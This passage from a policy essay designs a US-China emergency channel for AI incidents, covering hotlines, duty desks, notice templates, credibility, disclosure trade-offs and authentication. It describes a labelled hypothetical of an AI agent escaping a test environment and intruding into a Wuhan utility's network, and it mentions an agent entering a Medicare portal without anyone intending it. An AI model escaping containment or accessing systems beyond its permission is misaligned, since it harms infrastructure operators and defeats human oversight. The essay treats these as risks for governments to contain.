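Not answering can also be useful to China. Freeman and McFarland cite Chinese strategists who treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain bargaining power, which is harder to do while reassuring the opponent. They contrast China's refusal during the balloon incident with October 2020, when Chinese officers feared an American attack and took General Milley's call. China seems more willing to answer when it is the one that is afraid. This pattern would be encouraging if an AI incident were spreading through Chinese networks, but it rests on very few cases, and the PLA left Milley's next request waiting for weeks.

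### "Seat belts to speeders"

Some Chinese experts object to crisis mechanisms in principle. Hu Bo, who directs a maritime strategy centre at Peking University, explains this objection in the Center for International Security and Strategy's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023). The two militaries meet at sea and in the air more than ten times a day, mostly near China. He writes that, from Beijing's point of view, a code of conduct for these encounters would be "like giving seat belts to speeders", because it would let the United States manage the risks of operations that China wants it to stop.

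Zhang Tuosheng, a researcher at the Grandview Institution in Beijing, wrote in *Challenges Ahead in Crisis Management* (2024) that people in China fear American "guardrails" would work as an insurance policy for further pressure. In *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management* (2025), he wrote that China could not accept an approach in which the United States first creates a crisis and then demands help managing it, and he gave Pelosi's visit as an example.

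Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they are protected from the consequences. If a phone call could reliably stop a collision from becoming a fight, American commanders could order more missions off the Chinese coast at less risk. Doshi notes that China uses dangerous interceptions to discourage such missions by making them riskier. A dependable hotline would weaken that deterrent.

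The argument is coherent, but the record gives it limited support. American reconnaissance flights continued for decades without a dependable hotline, so the lack of one has not deterred them much. Once a collision has happened, refusing the call only makes it harder for both sides to find out what the other will do next.

These authors also want to keep hotlines. In *Current Mechanisms for China-US Maritime Crisis Management*, Hu (2022) wrote that the Defense Telephone Link was "form over substance", yet expected it to become indispensable as military competition grew. Zhang wants both governments to use their hotlines more often and with less advance notice, particularly before and during a crisis. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, goes further in *US and China should learn from the Cold War* and recommends the kind of professional contact that Washington and Moscow kept up despite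 their hostility.

The objection is weaker for AI incidents. An AI agent that escapes from a Californian company is not acting on government orders, unlike a US patrol off the Chinese coast, and a Chinese agent could just as easily break into computers in California. But Chinese officials could adapt the objection by arguing that a warning line lets American companies release dangerous models early and apologise afterwards. The best answer is to discuss prevention through the same dialogue. Zhang gives prevention priority over controlling escalation, and Bessent has said that the two sides will compare how they test models before release.

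### American habits that discourage an answer

A Chinese official trying to report an AI incident to Washington would have trouble working out whom to call, because several offices have related roles and none of them has been publicly named to take the call. The Treasury led the September talks, the White House science office speaks on AI governance, and the Pentagon has the military line. According to Elmgren and Koh, the State Department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats is expected to deal with AI models that have advanced cyber abilities, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main contact with the companies that build them.

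American officials also change jobs with each election. Freeman and McFarland suggest a non-political coordinator attached to the National Security Council who would stay on between administrations and maintain relationships with the Chinese leadership. The coordinator could help with introductions, but would have nothing to offer in a crisis without the new president's confidence.

Publicity is a more immediate problem. Zhao says that China prefers private bilateral contact for serious messages and uses multilateral meetings for publicity. The Pentagon's announcement that Beijing had refused the balloon call made a later acceptance look like giving in. A bestselling book revealed Milley's calls, which showed that a private reassurance may not stay private. Washington will sometimes have good reason to disclose a refusal, for instance to warn allies, but it should wait until there is no longer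 a chance of an answer.

Careless remarks about the purpose of the talks do similar damage. Jeannette Chu was one of the former officials who argued in July 2026 that AI talks would reveal China's weaknesses to Washington. Chow reported that she even mentioned understanding "how to exploit it".

The United States has also lost some unofficial contacts. Freeman and McFarland credit Track 2 dialogues, talks between non-official experts, with conveying Chinese fears to the Pentagon in 2020. They regret the closure of the US Institute of Peace and the hollowing out of the Wilson Center. Both worked at the institute, so they have a stake in the argument, but the 2020 example is a good one.

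### Who should be at each end?

A good point of contact needs the authority to act, enough technical knowledge to understand the message, and the ability to respond quickly. No pair of officials has all three. The ratings below are judgements based on the earlier crises and on what each office does.

| Pair | Authority | Technical knowledge | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two presidents | Highest | Depends on advisers | Days in past crises |
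| National security adviser and foreign minister | High, though the Chinese military may not follow the ministry | Low | Hours to a day |
| Treasury secretary and vice-premier | High on trade, uncertain on security | Low, except on attacks on banks | Good between negotiating rounds, poor in a dispute |
| Defence ministries | Limited on the Chinese side | Good on weapons, limited on civilian models | Up to 48 hours to set up a call; quickly cut off in a dispute |
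| Cyber agencies | Can alert or direct network operators | High | Could be fast with night staff |
| AI testing institutes | Low | High | Could be fast with night staff |
| Companies | Can switch off their own systems | Highest for their own models | Minutes to hours if they have each other's numbers |

The presidents should come in late. They can settle any issue, but Hu observes that their contacts cover the whole relationship, so trade and ideology tend to crowd out maritime safety. A software fault would face the same competition for their time. A call between presidents also makes an incident look grave before anyone knows whether it is.

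The national security adviser and the foreign minister are a better pair for urgent decisions. Chinese diplomats have usually been the first to respond, and both officials can reach their presidents. But the ministry's promises may not bind the military, as the Hainan incident showed. If a Chinese military unit ran the system at fault, the minister might first learn of the incident from the Americans.

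Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel out of military hands because political disputes disrupt military contacts most easily, a view the record since 2022 supports. The defence ministries still have to handle autonomous weapons, because only they can order a ship's captain to hold fire. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defence channels for autonomous weapons and build separate groups for technical, industry and cyber matters.

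For civilian incidents, Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical agencies. The State Department would lead on the American side with help from CAISI, which has agreements to test the main developers' models before release. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that oversees security assessments of Chinese models. They also consider letting the regulator lead, because it has the engineers and is close to senior leaders. That might be faster, but an American official may hesitate to send details of a weakness to an agency that is partly a Communist Party body.

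Companies could often act before governments. If an American agent were running on a Chinese cloud provider's servers, an engineer at the developer could tell the provider which accounts to close before the two governments had arranged interpreters. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed system lacked private-sector involvement. But a company cannot speak for its government's intentions, and its lawyers may not let it describe the fault. The governments should agree in advance which technical details companies may exchange without asking permission, and require companies to tell both desks when they are in contact.

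In practice, several of these people have to act in a fixed order. In the case of the agent in the Wuhan power company's network, the duty officer at the Chinese Foreign Ministry sends a question to the State Department desk, where an officer confirms receipt and wakes an engineer at CAISI. The engineer calls the developer. If the developer can stop the agent, the desks may be able to handle the whole incident. If the Chinese side suspects an attack, the national security adviser calls the foreign minister with whatever the engineers have found. Each person acts within their authority, so the developer can close a user account without waiting for a president.

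### What follows from using the trade track

The AI incident channel has developed amid trade negotiations. Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Bessent first described it in September, when he and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer presented a new Board of Trade and possible tariff cuts. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he was still speaking for the channel in November.

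The trade track has advantages. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng meet often, know each other and have their presidents' attention. Both governments want something from the trade talks, so they have kept those talks going when military contacts failed. Without the trade track, there might be no agreement on a channel.

The risk is that the channel becomes leverage in other disputes. Elmgren and Koh say that China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier bilateral mechanisms and may do so again. Negotiators kept chip export controls out of the AI talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That helps, but the same officials are responsible for both subjects. If Washington sanctioned a large Chinese AI company, Vice Premier He could protest by refusing to use the channel.

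Contact between trade officials is also slow during trade disputes. In October 2025, U.S. officials asked for a call as soon as they learned of China's rare earth controls, but Bessent and Vice Premier He did not speak until nine days later. An AI incident during that time would have gone to officials who were not speaking to each other.

A channel can also lapse when the talks that oversee it stop. This seems to have happened to the 2016 cyber hotline, which depended on a ministers' dialogue for review, when the ministers stopped meeting. The trade negotiators are well placed to get the AI incident channel approved, but they should then hand it to an office with its own staff and budget, under a written rule that keeps its messages out of any trade negotiation. Bessent and Vice Premier He could still step in if the desks couldn't resolve a problem.

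### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The main alternative to a call between senior people is a pair of offices whose staff exchange messages every day. In 1983 a working group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres where staff would watch for nuclear incidents 24 hours a day and discuss each side's forces and doctrines. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount how the Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower, purely nuclear role, which the 1987 agreement gave the centres.

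The American nuclear risk reduction centre is in the State Department, while its Russian counterpart is in the Ministry of Defence. This is a useful precedent for an AI incident channel, because Washington could likewise use diplomats while Beijing used its internet regulator, as long as each office could reach the right people in its own country.

A handful of officers are on duty at the American centre at any moment, according to TIME. The centre has two backup sites, and its lines to Russia run over both satellites and undersea cables. When a message arrives, an officer translates it and immediately passes it to the agencies that need it. Most messages follow formats the governments negotiated beforehand, so a notice that a missile has moved between bases is in effect already authorised, and no senior official has to approve the contact.

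The volume is considerable. In the first year the two centres exchanged 1,800 messages under two agreements. Later most of the traffic with Russia came from New START, the 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The American centre's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov the figures:

| Year | New START notices from Russia | New START notices to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 |
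| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 |

The 2022 total comes to nearly six messages a day, in a year when the United States was arming Ukraine in its war with Russia. With its other partners included, the American centre handled just under 5,000 messages that year. Only twelve were service or miscellaneous messages, the category most likely to include an unusual warning. The routine traffic keeps staff and equipment ready for the rare message that does not fit a standard format.

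The centre sent one of those on 11 September 2001. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the military's own link to Moscow just as the United States was raising its forces' alert level. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell the Russians about the alert and add, "This is not directed at Russia".

In 1995, Norwegian scientists notified the Russian Foreign Ministry before launching a research rocket, but the notice never reached the people running Russia's missile warning system. The operators detected the rocket, and President Yeltsin spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think notifying the Russian centre instead would have prevented the scare. That is likely, since the centre belonged to the ministry that needed the information. They add that nobody can show how far the centres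 have lowered the risk of war. Gottemoeller was once the State Department's senior arms control official, and a sceptic would want evidence from more than two episodes.

### What survived after 2022

Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The United States kept sending its notices for a few months, hoping that Russia would resume, and stopped in June. TIME reported later that year that officials expected Russian notifications to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. The test messages continued every two hours, but the remaining notices were mainly of occasional missile launches, which must be reported under a separate 1988 agreement.

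New START expired in February 2026. Russian officials have since repeated their commitment to launch notices and nuclear crisis communication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Russia has therefore stopped sending most of the information but kept the desk that handles it. The lost notices told each side a great deal about the other's forces, but the desk matters more to someone designing an emergency line.

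The US-Soviet model may not carry over to China. The Stimson Center notes that Washington and Moscow reached their Cold War agreements while relations were improving and their arsenals were roughly equal. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that the Chinese government is not used to routine messages without constant supervision from above. The United States has proposed launch notices and a crisis communication arrangement among the five main nuclear powers, but they had not agreed by May 2026. China reportedly gave Washington little warning before it tested a submarine-launched missile that July.

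Other evidence is more encouraging. China already has an agreement with Russia on launch notices, so it is familiar with the practice. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and the Russian president agreed that their countries would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. An AI desk would also require less of Beijing than a nuclear one, because Beijing would not have to reveal where any weapons are.

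The existing American centre could host it. The centre has handled cyber notifications with Russia since 2013, and Elmgren and Koh suggest copying its management structure, with a diplomat as director and a CAISI official as deputy. The centre would need new staff, since the US State Department web page *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, archived in 2020, lists six working languages and Chinese is not one of them. TIME found the centre experimenting with machine translation in case it could not hire enough linguists. Machine translation would do for a test message, but a person should check anything that mentions an attack.

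Unlike the nuclear centres, an AI desk would have no treaty supplying it with thousands of notices a year, so the two governments would have to find routine messages to send through it. They could exchange notices about public incidents and software fixes, as well as updates to the list of people on call.

### Making an answer more likely

The easiest improvement is a written order that lets a duty officer acknowledge any message. In a proposal that Freeman and McFarland endorse, Christian Ruhl recommends a text line that allows the recipient to confirm receipt without a formal reply. The officer would send the time and the name of the office that now has the message. The order addresses both the lack of authority and the personal risk, because the officer would be following instructions rather than choosing to talk to foreigners.

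An acknowledgment confirms that a message arrived, but it doesn't ensure that the recipient will act on it. In 2016 a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The crew acknowledged the Americans' radio messages asking for it back, then ignored them and kept the drone.

The channel therefore also needs a deadline for replies. For an incident that is still spreading, reasonable targets would be fifteen minutes to acknowledge a message and two hours to give a first answer. "We are checking and will write again at 06:00" should count as an answer, because a short deadline might otherwise push an official into denying something that turns out to be true. The desks could exchange network addresses while the leadership took longer to decide its position.

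Regular tests find broken equipment. If a line fails at a random moment, the fault goes unnoticed on average for half the interval between tests. That is an hour with tests every two hours and about fifteen days with monthly tests. Frequent tests also make silence easier to interpret. If the Chinese desk answers a test at 10:00 but does not acknowledge an urgent message at 10:20, the American officer can be fairly confident that the line works and that the problem is with people or politics, and should try the embassy.

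Chen (2023) argues that the two countries should keep their hotline for true emergencies, and that better communication needs a foundation of trust. He has a point about calls between ministers, which lose their urgency if they are used for complaints, but test messages contain no complaints and take up no minister's time. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University disagrees about trust, telling Lim and Kok that an AI notification system does not require strategic trust beforehand, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. That seems right for the first message about a runaway agent, although the recipient still has to decide how much of it to believe.

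Joint drills test the steps that a line check misses. American and Chinese officials rehearsed cyber scenarios in 2016, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov recommend crisis communication exercises among the nuclear powers. A useful AI drill would start without warning at three in the morning in Beijing, on a public holiday, and a second would do the same to Washington. Each side would time four things:

- how long the desk took to acknowledge the message
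- how long it took to translate it
- when an engineer who understood it joined
- when somebody with authority to act on it heard about it

Both governments will dislike sharing poor results, so they could begin by exchanging only the first figure and keeping the others private. If a desk acknowledges a call in four minutes but then needs nine hours to find an engineer, that result is useful to its own government even if the other side never sees it.

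### A promise to keep the line open

The two governments could also promise not to suspend the channel during a dispute, but the promise might fail when it was most needed. If Beijing wanted to punish Washington by refusing contact, breaking the promise would make the signal stronger. Beijing could also cut off contact without formally suspending the channel. Elmgren and Koh note that China left the Defense Telephone Link in place during the Pelosi crisis, but that cancelling the talks around it made the line effectively unusable.

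One response is a narrower commitment, under which duty officers would keep acknowledging messages and exchanging technical facts while leaders remained free to refuse calls, cancel visits and call off negotiations. Beijing would still have plenty of ways to show anger, and it would have less reason to close a low-profile desk, since few people would notice. Freeman and McFarland recommend low-profile channels for much the same reason. Russia publicly suspended the treaty while its centre kept answering the test messages, which is the best example of a government separating political protest from routine communication.

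Self-interest is a stronger argument against cutting off AI warnings, if it holds, because a government that does so may miss one about its own hospitals or power stations. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against political bargaining is for both sides to see roughly equal risk. They find signs that Beijing sees the risk: Xi has spoken about losing control of technology, and the national emergency plan now covers AI incidents. But the two sides will not feel equally exposed in every case. If an American model is out of control only in American networks, Chinese leaders lose nothing by staying silent, and some may be content to watch.

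The sender can also keep sending messages without getting replies. The United States did this with its New START notices for several months in 2023. This did not persuade Russia to resume its participation, but a warning about an AI agent could be useful in Beijing even if no one acknowledged it. One-way messages would not help Washington find out what a Chinese company's model was doing, because that requires an answer.

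None of these replies fully answers the objection. In the Russian case, the two governments had exchanged routine messages for decades, while China has withdrawn from contact with the United States several times. American politicians might also suspend the line after an attack they blamed on Beijing. A narrow promise is still worth having because it requires little of either government, and officials who want to keep the desk open can cite it. The procedures should also give the duty officer in Washington a list of fallbacks to use if no receipt arrives within fifteen minutes, starting with the Chinese embassy's night number and ending with a third country that both governments have agreed to use. China and the United States passed messages through Pakistan and Romania in the early 1970s.

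## Writing a message the other side can believe

A government that had caused an AI incident on purpose would probably call it an accident, so neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to believe the other when it says an incident was accidental. The sender can make its message more believable by giving details that the recipient's engineers can check, and by doing things an attacker would avoid. But those details can expose an unrepaired software flaw or an intelligence source, so the sender has to decide what to leave out.

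### What the notice should contain

The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents provides a good starting list of what a message should include. Article 5, in the text published by the Irish Statute Book, covers the time, place and nature of the accident, the facility involved, the "assumed or established cause" and how the accident is likely to develop. Governments have to supply only what they know at the time, but Article 2 in the United Nations Treaty Series (1986) requires them to notify "forthwith", so they cannot wait until the list is complete.

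The European Union's form for companies, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate spaces for when the incident happened, when somebody detected it and when the manufacturer realised it was reportable. Giving only one of these dates to hide an embarrassing gap is a mistake, because the recipient may find the others in its own records and wonder what the sender was doing in between.

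A message between rivals should also state the sender's intentions, ask for something specific and give the time of the next one. Here is how an American desk might report the agent in the Wuhan power company's network.

*Invented example. No such incident has happened.*

> INITIAL NOTICE, URGENT
>
> From the US desk to the Chinese desk, 20 January 2027, 07:10 UTC (15:10 in Beijing).
>
> Event: An American company's AI agent has entered computers at a power company in Wuhan without permission. The first known entry was at 03:25 UTC today. The American company noticed at 05:50 and told us at 06:20.
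>
> Systems affected: At least 14 office computers and one maintenance server. We do not know whether the agent reached equipment that controls the power supply.
>
> Still active: Possibly. At 06:55 the American company cut the agent off from the AI model that directs it. Programs the agent left behind may still be running.
>
> Cause: The agent left a test environment. We do not know how, or whether anyone outside the company interfered.
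>
> Intent: The US government wants this activity to stop. The company says it did not tell the agent to enter these computers. We are still checking whether any US agency was involved.
>
> Steps taken: The company has stopped the test and is preserving its records.
>
> Requests: Please confirm receipt, block the 11 network addresses below, search for the four file fingerprints below, and keep your logs.
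>
> Sharing: You may give the addresses and fingerprints to any network operator.
>
> Next message: 08:10 UTC, even if we have nothing new.

The addresses and fingerprints would follow as plain text. The notice should not include files or repair tools, because Chinese engineers would be foolish to open or run them if they arrived from Washington during a suspected American attack.

The last sentence under "Intent" would be the hardest to get approved. Officials would prefer a flat denial, but nobody could have checked with every secret programme within fifty minutes of the company's call. The duty officer can honestly say what the government wants now, and add an answer about the past when there is one.

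Elmgren and Koh would limit notices to technical facts and keep out attribution and intelligence. Under that limit, a sender could still state its own intentions but could not guess who else might be responsible. They suggest basing a common template on existing work, including the OECD's reporting framework and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. The European Commission also wants its rules to fit the OECD's work, so companies might eventually give several governments similar information. Those systems would help officials classify incidents consistently, but a duty officer handling an urgent incident needs a much shorter form.

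### Why a denial proves so little

CIA analysts considering a Moscow hotline in 1961 saw that a government planning an attack would give the same general assurances of peace as an innocent one. A message reassures a careful reader only if an innocent sender is more likely to send it than a guilty one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials at first think the Wuhan intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect the United States to deny an attack 95% of the time if it is innocent and 90% of the time if it is guilty. After a denial, they should put the chance of an accident at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, so the denial barely changes their estimate.

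Suppose the Americans also supply a working list of the agent's addresses and files. An innocent government might do this 80% of the time, but a guilty one perhaps 20%, because the list would help China shut down the operation. Chinese officials who had given an accident a 50% chance should then raise it to 80%. If they had started at 20%, the same list would bring them to 50%. Good evidence can therefore leave a hostile reader undecided, which may still be enough to delay retaliation.

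### Details an attacker would rather keep

A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. An engineer in Wuhan can calculate the hashes of files on the power company's machines and compare them with the American list. A match is strong evidence that the files are identical. But changing even one character of a file gives it a different hash, so an agent that rewrites its own tools will escape this search. The notice should also describe behaviour that is harder to change, such as the accounts the agent uses or the kind of machine it looks for.

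The time of the cut-off is also useful, because if the company really disconnected the agent at 06:55, the power company's logs should show the agent's connections to the American servers failing from then on. But an agent that stops on Washington's orders can look like one that Washington was directing all along, so the sender should explain who stopped it and how.

None of these checks proves intent, and an attacker could disclose one set of tools and hide another. The recipient should treat a correct list as a reason to work with the sender on this problem, but keep searching for others.

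Restraint is easier to believe when the other side can see it. During the Hainan crisis, three American warships stayed near the island while the two governments argued about the accident. In the Wuhan case, the United States could suspend similar tests by the same developer and hold back military activity that might look like preparation to exploit a blackout. China could observe the military restraint with its own ships and radars. A promise to stop testing would be less convincing because China would have to rely on American records to verify it.

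Admissions can also persuade, because they create problems for the government that makes them. An American government that names the company and concedes that its test failed invites lawsuits, hearings and demands for compensation. A government inventing a cover story would probably choose one that caused it less trouble.

According to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The two governments should copy that rule. Protecting the sender would make each admission slightly less convincing, but officials would send more notices and send them sooner, which probably matters more.

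A record of accurate notices takes the longest to build. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with information sharing that requires little from either side and working up to closer cooperation. The reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose would let officials compare early notices with what investigators later found. An incorrect first notice need not damage the record if the sender marked the point as uncertain and corrected it promptly. OpenAI's assurance to Australia about credentials did damage because the correction took eighteen days.

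A government could send fifty honest notices about small accidents and lie in the fifty-first, when it has much more to gain. A good record is therefore evidence that the desk sending the notices is competent and usually honest, but weaker evidence of what the government's leaders would do on the eve of a war.

### What the same details give away

Guest and Williams identify two risks in unofficial AI talks between the countries, and both apply equally to notices. Participants may spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or accidentally reveal how capable a country's or developer's systems already are. A notice about a cyber incident may also disclose a software flaw.

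| Detail | Use to the recipient | What it may reveal | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | Blocking the agent | Whose traffic the sender's agencies can watch | Addresses from the company's own records |
| How the agent got in | Closing the hole | A flaw that hackers could use elsewhere | The product affected and a temporary fix |
| What the agent can do | Judging the danger | How advanced an unreleased model is | Only what it did in this incident |
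| How the sender found out | Judging the report's reliability | An intelligence source | "Company records", if that is true |

Even the safer versions carry some risk, because naming the product shows a skilled team where to look, and AI models can now help them search it for flaws. But if the agent is already using the flaw inside China, Chinese investigators may soon find it anyway, so the sender loses less by describing it.

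Intelligence sources are a harder problem, because companies do not always hold the important evidence. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) uses ten cases to test a system for sorting incidents. In one, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence had planted propaganda in material used to train AI models. The AI systems' own records did not reveal the links, which analysts and journalists uncovered through intelligence work, reporting and outside audits. A government with evidence of that kind may have to either expose how it got the evidence or send a warning nobody can check.

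Officials should decide before an incident which fields of a notice the desk may fill in without approval and which need it. A lawyer, an intelligence officer and an engineer could agree on these together. If one sensitive detail is still awaiting a ruling, the desk should send the rest of the notice.

The recipient also needs permission to use what it gets. Under a rule like the limit on sharing in the 2014 military memorandum, Chinese officials could receive the list of addresses but not be allowed to give it to the power company. The "Sharing" line in the sample deals with this.

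### What counts as losing control?

American and Chinese experts have spent years working out what each side means by its terms. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

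The experts write parallel glossaries instead of negotiating a single text. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that they exchanged 20 AI risk terms at a round in Munich in February 2025, and that each side then defined the same nine. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part in the dialogue, told China Daily that the work is partly "about understanding why we define things differently".

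For example, American and Chinese glossaries define "loss of control" differently. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024, since updated) defines it as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), also covers any system that "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives". OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal seems to meet the Chinese definition, since nobody had meant it to break in. Whether it meets the American one is debatable, because OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent if its staff had noticed.

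The Chinese text also covers terrorists learning from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. An American official would probably call that misuse, since the model may be working as designed.

The word "control" also has a legal meaning that could cause a misunderstanding. In the Chinese paper, the military law scholar Li Qiang suggests adapting two international law tests of whether a state controls an armed group. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the act. "Overall control" is broader, covering a state that funds, trains or equips a group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. If the United States announced a "loss of control", a Chinese lawyer might read it as the start of an argument that the United States was not responsible.

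Ordinary-sounding words can be just as risky. In the American glossary, a catastrophic risk is one that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. By that definition, an official could tell Beijing that an incident with tens of millions of casualties was "not catastrophic." Even "AI" has meant everything from face-swapping apps to autonomous weapons in past US-China talks, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*.

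The glossaries are unofficial, and neither government has to adopt them. They are most useful for showing officials which words to keep out of an urgent message. For example, "The company cannot stop the copies in Wuhan" is better and easier to translate than "loss of control".

The desks could translate the standard parts of a notice in advance and agree on both versions, leaving only the facts of the incident to translate when it happens. The sender should state what they checked, because "We have no evidence that the agent reached the control equipment" could mean that engineers searched the equipment thoroughly or that nobody has looked.

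### Proving who sent it

The first message should be in writing, for much the same reasons that Washington and Moscow chose text for their hotline in 1963. Network addresses are also nearly impossible to dictate accurately through an interpreter. A voice call is useful afterwards, when engineers have questions or a leader needs to give a personal assurance. Video adds little except a sense of the other person's manner, and it is no longer good evidence of their identity.

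An impostor could use AI to copy the American duty officer's voice convincingly, phone the Chinese desk, and ask it to disconnect the port of Shanghai. The Chinese officer should hang up, call the number already on file, and wait for written confirmation before doing anything disruptive. This rule would stop most impostors, provided officials follow it even when the caller sounds frightened and senior.

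*Last Chance* (Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security, 2020) describes a more thorough design for text messages on CATALINK, a proposed backup hotline for nuclear-armed states. Representatives of the two governments would meet in person before any crisis and exchange secret encryption keys. Each message would carry a check calculated with the key, so the receiving device could reject a message that an outsider had forged or altered. The operator would log in with a password and a small physical security key.

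Because both governments would hold the same secret key, either could in principle have created any message between them. Neither could therefore use the encryption to prove to the public that the other had sent a particular admission, which is an advantage for a channel that depends on admissions. The alternative, a digital signature that only the sender can produce, would settle later arguments about who wrote what but would make a leaked notice more damaging.

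The encryption shows that a message came from a device with the right key, and the login gives some assurance about who was using it. Neither shows that the officer has authority or is telling the truth. The desks should exchange lists of duty officers and what each is authorized to agree to. They should also agree on a distress code to warn that the system itself may be compromised, as CATALINK's designers recommend.

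### A line that works when networks fail

An AI incident could break the connection that officials need to discuss it. An agent might disrupt a telecommunications company, or network operators might cut international links to stop it spreading. The agent might also have gained access to the desk's email. The AI incident channel should have equipment that is separate from ordinary office systems and at least one independent route between the countries.

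CATALINK takes this idea to its extreme. Each leader would have a "Puck", a small computer with as few parts as possible that only encrypts and sends short messages. The Puck would connect to a permanent network of relays that could use fibre, satellites or radio. If one relay failed, the message would take another path. This is called a mesh network, and a wireless one kept working in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.

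Starting the device, then writing, sending, decrypting and reading a message would take about ten minutes if the recipient was ready. Translating messages in advance could shorten this a lot. The sender would get a read receipt only after the recipient's Puck had decrypted the message. The relays would carry a constant stream of encrypted traffic, so an eavesdropper could not tell when a real message was being sent.

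A short written notice suits a bad connection. Without its lists, the sample above is under 2,000 characters, or at most about 16,000 bits in a simple encoding. At 100 bits per second, which is far too slow for a video call, it would take less than three minutes to send.

Neither government would trust a hotline built by the other, so the designers propose publishing the entire design, including that of the processor. China could then inspect the design and make the chips in its own factories. Steins (2025), in *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications*, reports that participants at a 2024 workshop also wanted Chinese and Russian engineers to comment on the blueprints. This kind of review would be worth copying for AI, because officials are more likely to rely on a device that their own engineers have tried to break.

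CATALINK is still a proposal. Its designers estimated in 2020 that a prototype Puck would take a year and cost $10 million to $12 million, and that the network would cost another $18 million to $22 million over two years. The public prototype, n2vi's *hotline*, includes code that has exchanged a few messages but is far from a usable product. In December 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, which now hosts the project, still called it a blueprint and urged governments to adopt it in *New Video Narrated by Rose Gottemoeller Spotlights “CATALINK”* (2025).

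It would also be the wrong system for most AI incidents, even if it existed. Its developers want to reserve it for national leaders and their official successors, because any doubt about who speaks for a country would defeat its purpose. An AI desk needs junior staff to send routine messages every day. The two governments could adopt the system's in-person key exchange, stored translations and separate equipment without waiting for a global network. A satellite link with a radio backup would cover most failures short of nuclear war.

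### When someone misuses the channel

False alarms are the most likely problem and the easiest to handle. Investigators will sometimes blame an AI system that had nothing to do with the event. One case in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* involves a suspect who already knew some toxicology, and AI involvement is unconfirmed. The paper's system sorts cases into those to escalate, those that deserve an alert and those to discard. An alert category would let a duty officer pass on a doubtful report without presenting it as an emergency. If the report proves wrong, the sender should withdraw it in writing, and the recipient should not punish the sender for reporting it.

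Deliberate deception is harder to stop. During a real attack, a government could report a harmless accident elsewhere to draw the other side's engineers away. It could also invent an intrusion and ask the recipient to switch off something valuable. Recipients can limit the damage by checking the report against their own systems before taking any disruptive step, and by keeping some engineers on other work. These precautions protect against bad requests but do much less against a true report that omits the most important fact.

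Questions can be used to gather intelligence. If Washington asked how the power company had detected the agent and which other utilities use the same equipment, the answers would help American hackers as much as American engineers. The sample notice contains neither question, only requests that China confirm receipt and protect itself. A good rule would be to explain how each question would help stop the incident, and to let the recipient decline to answer without breaking off contact. The rule would discourage the crudest attempts to gather intelligence, but a clever question can also have an honest purpose.

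A government may also send a notice mainly to protect its reputation. Suppose criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank. Washington could notify Beijing that "a Chinese AI system" is responsible, then tell the press that China had been warned and did nothing. The notice may need to name the model, since its developer might know how to detect it, but it should distinguish the developer from the people using the model. If both sides kept a log of messages and receipts, it would help settle whether a warning had arrived. The two governments have disagreed about this in disputes over both satellites and rare earths.

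The log would not stop either side from publishing a selective account. The governments could agree to keep notices private until an incident is over and to tell each other before releasing one, but politicians under pressure might break that promise, particularly if people have died. Officials should write every notice assuming it may be published, but still include the facts that make it useful.
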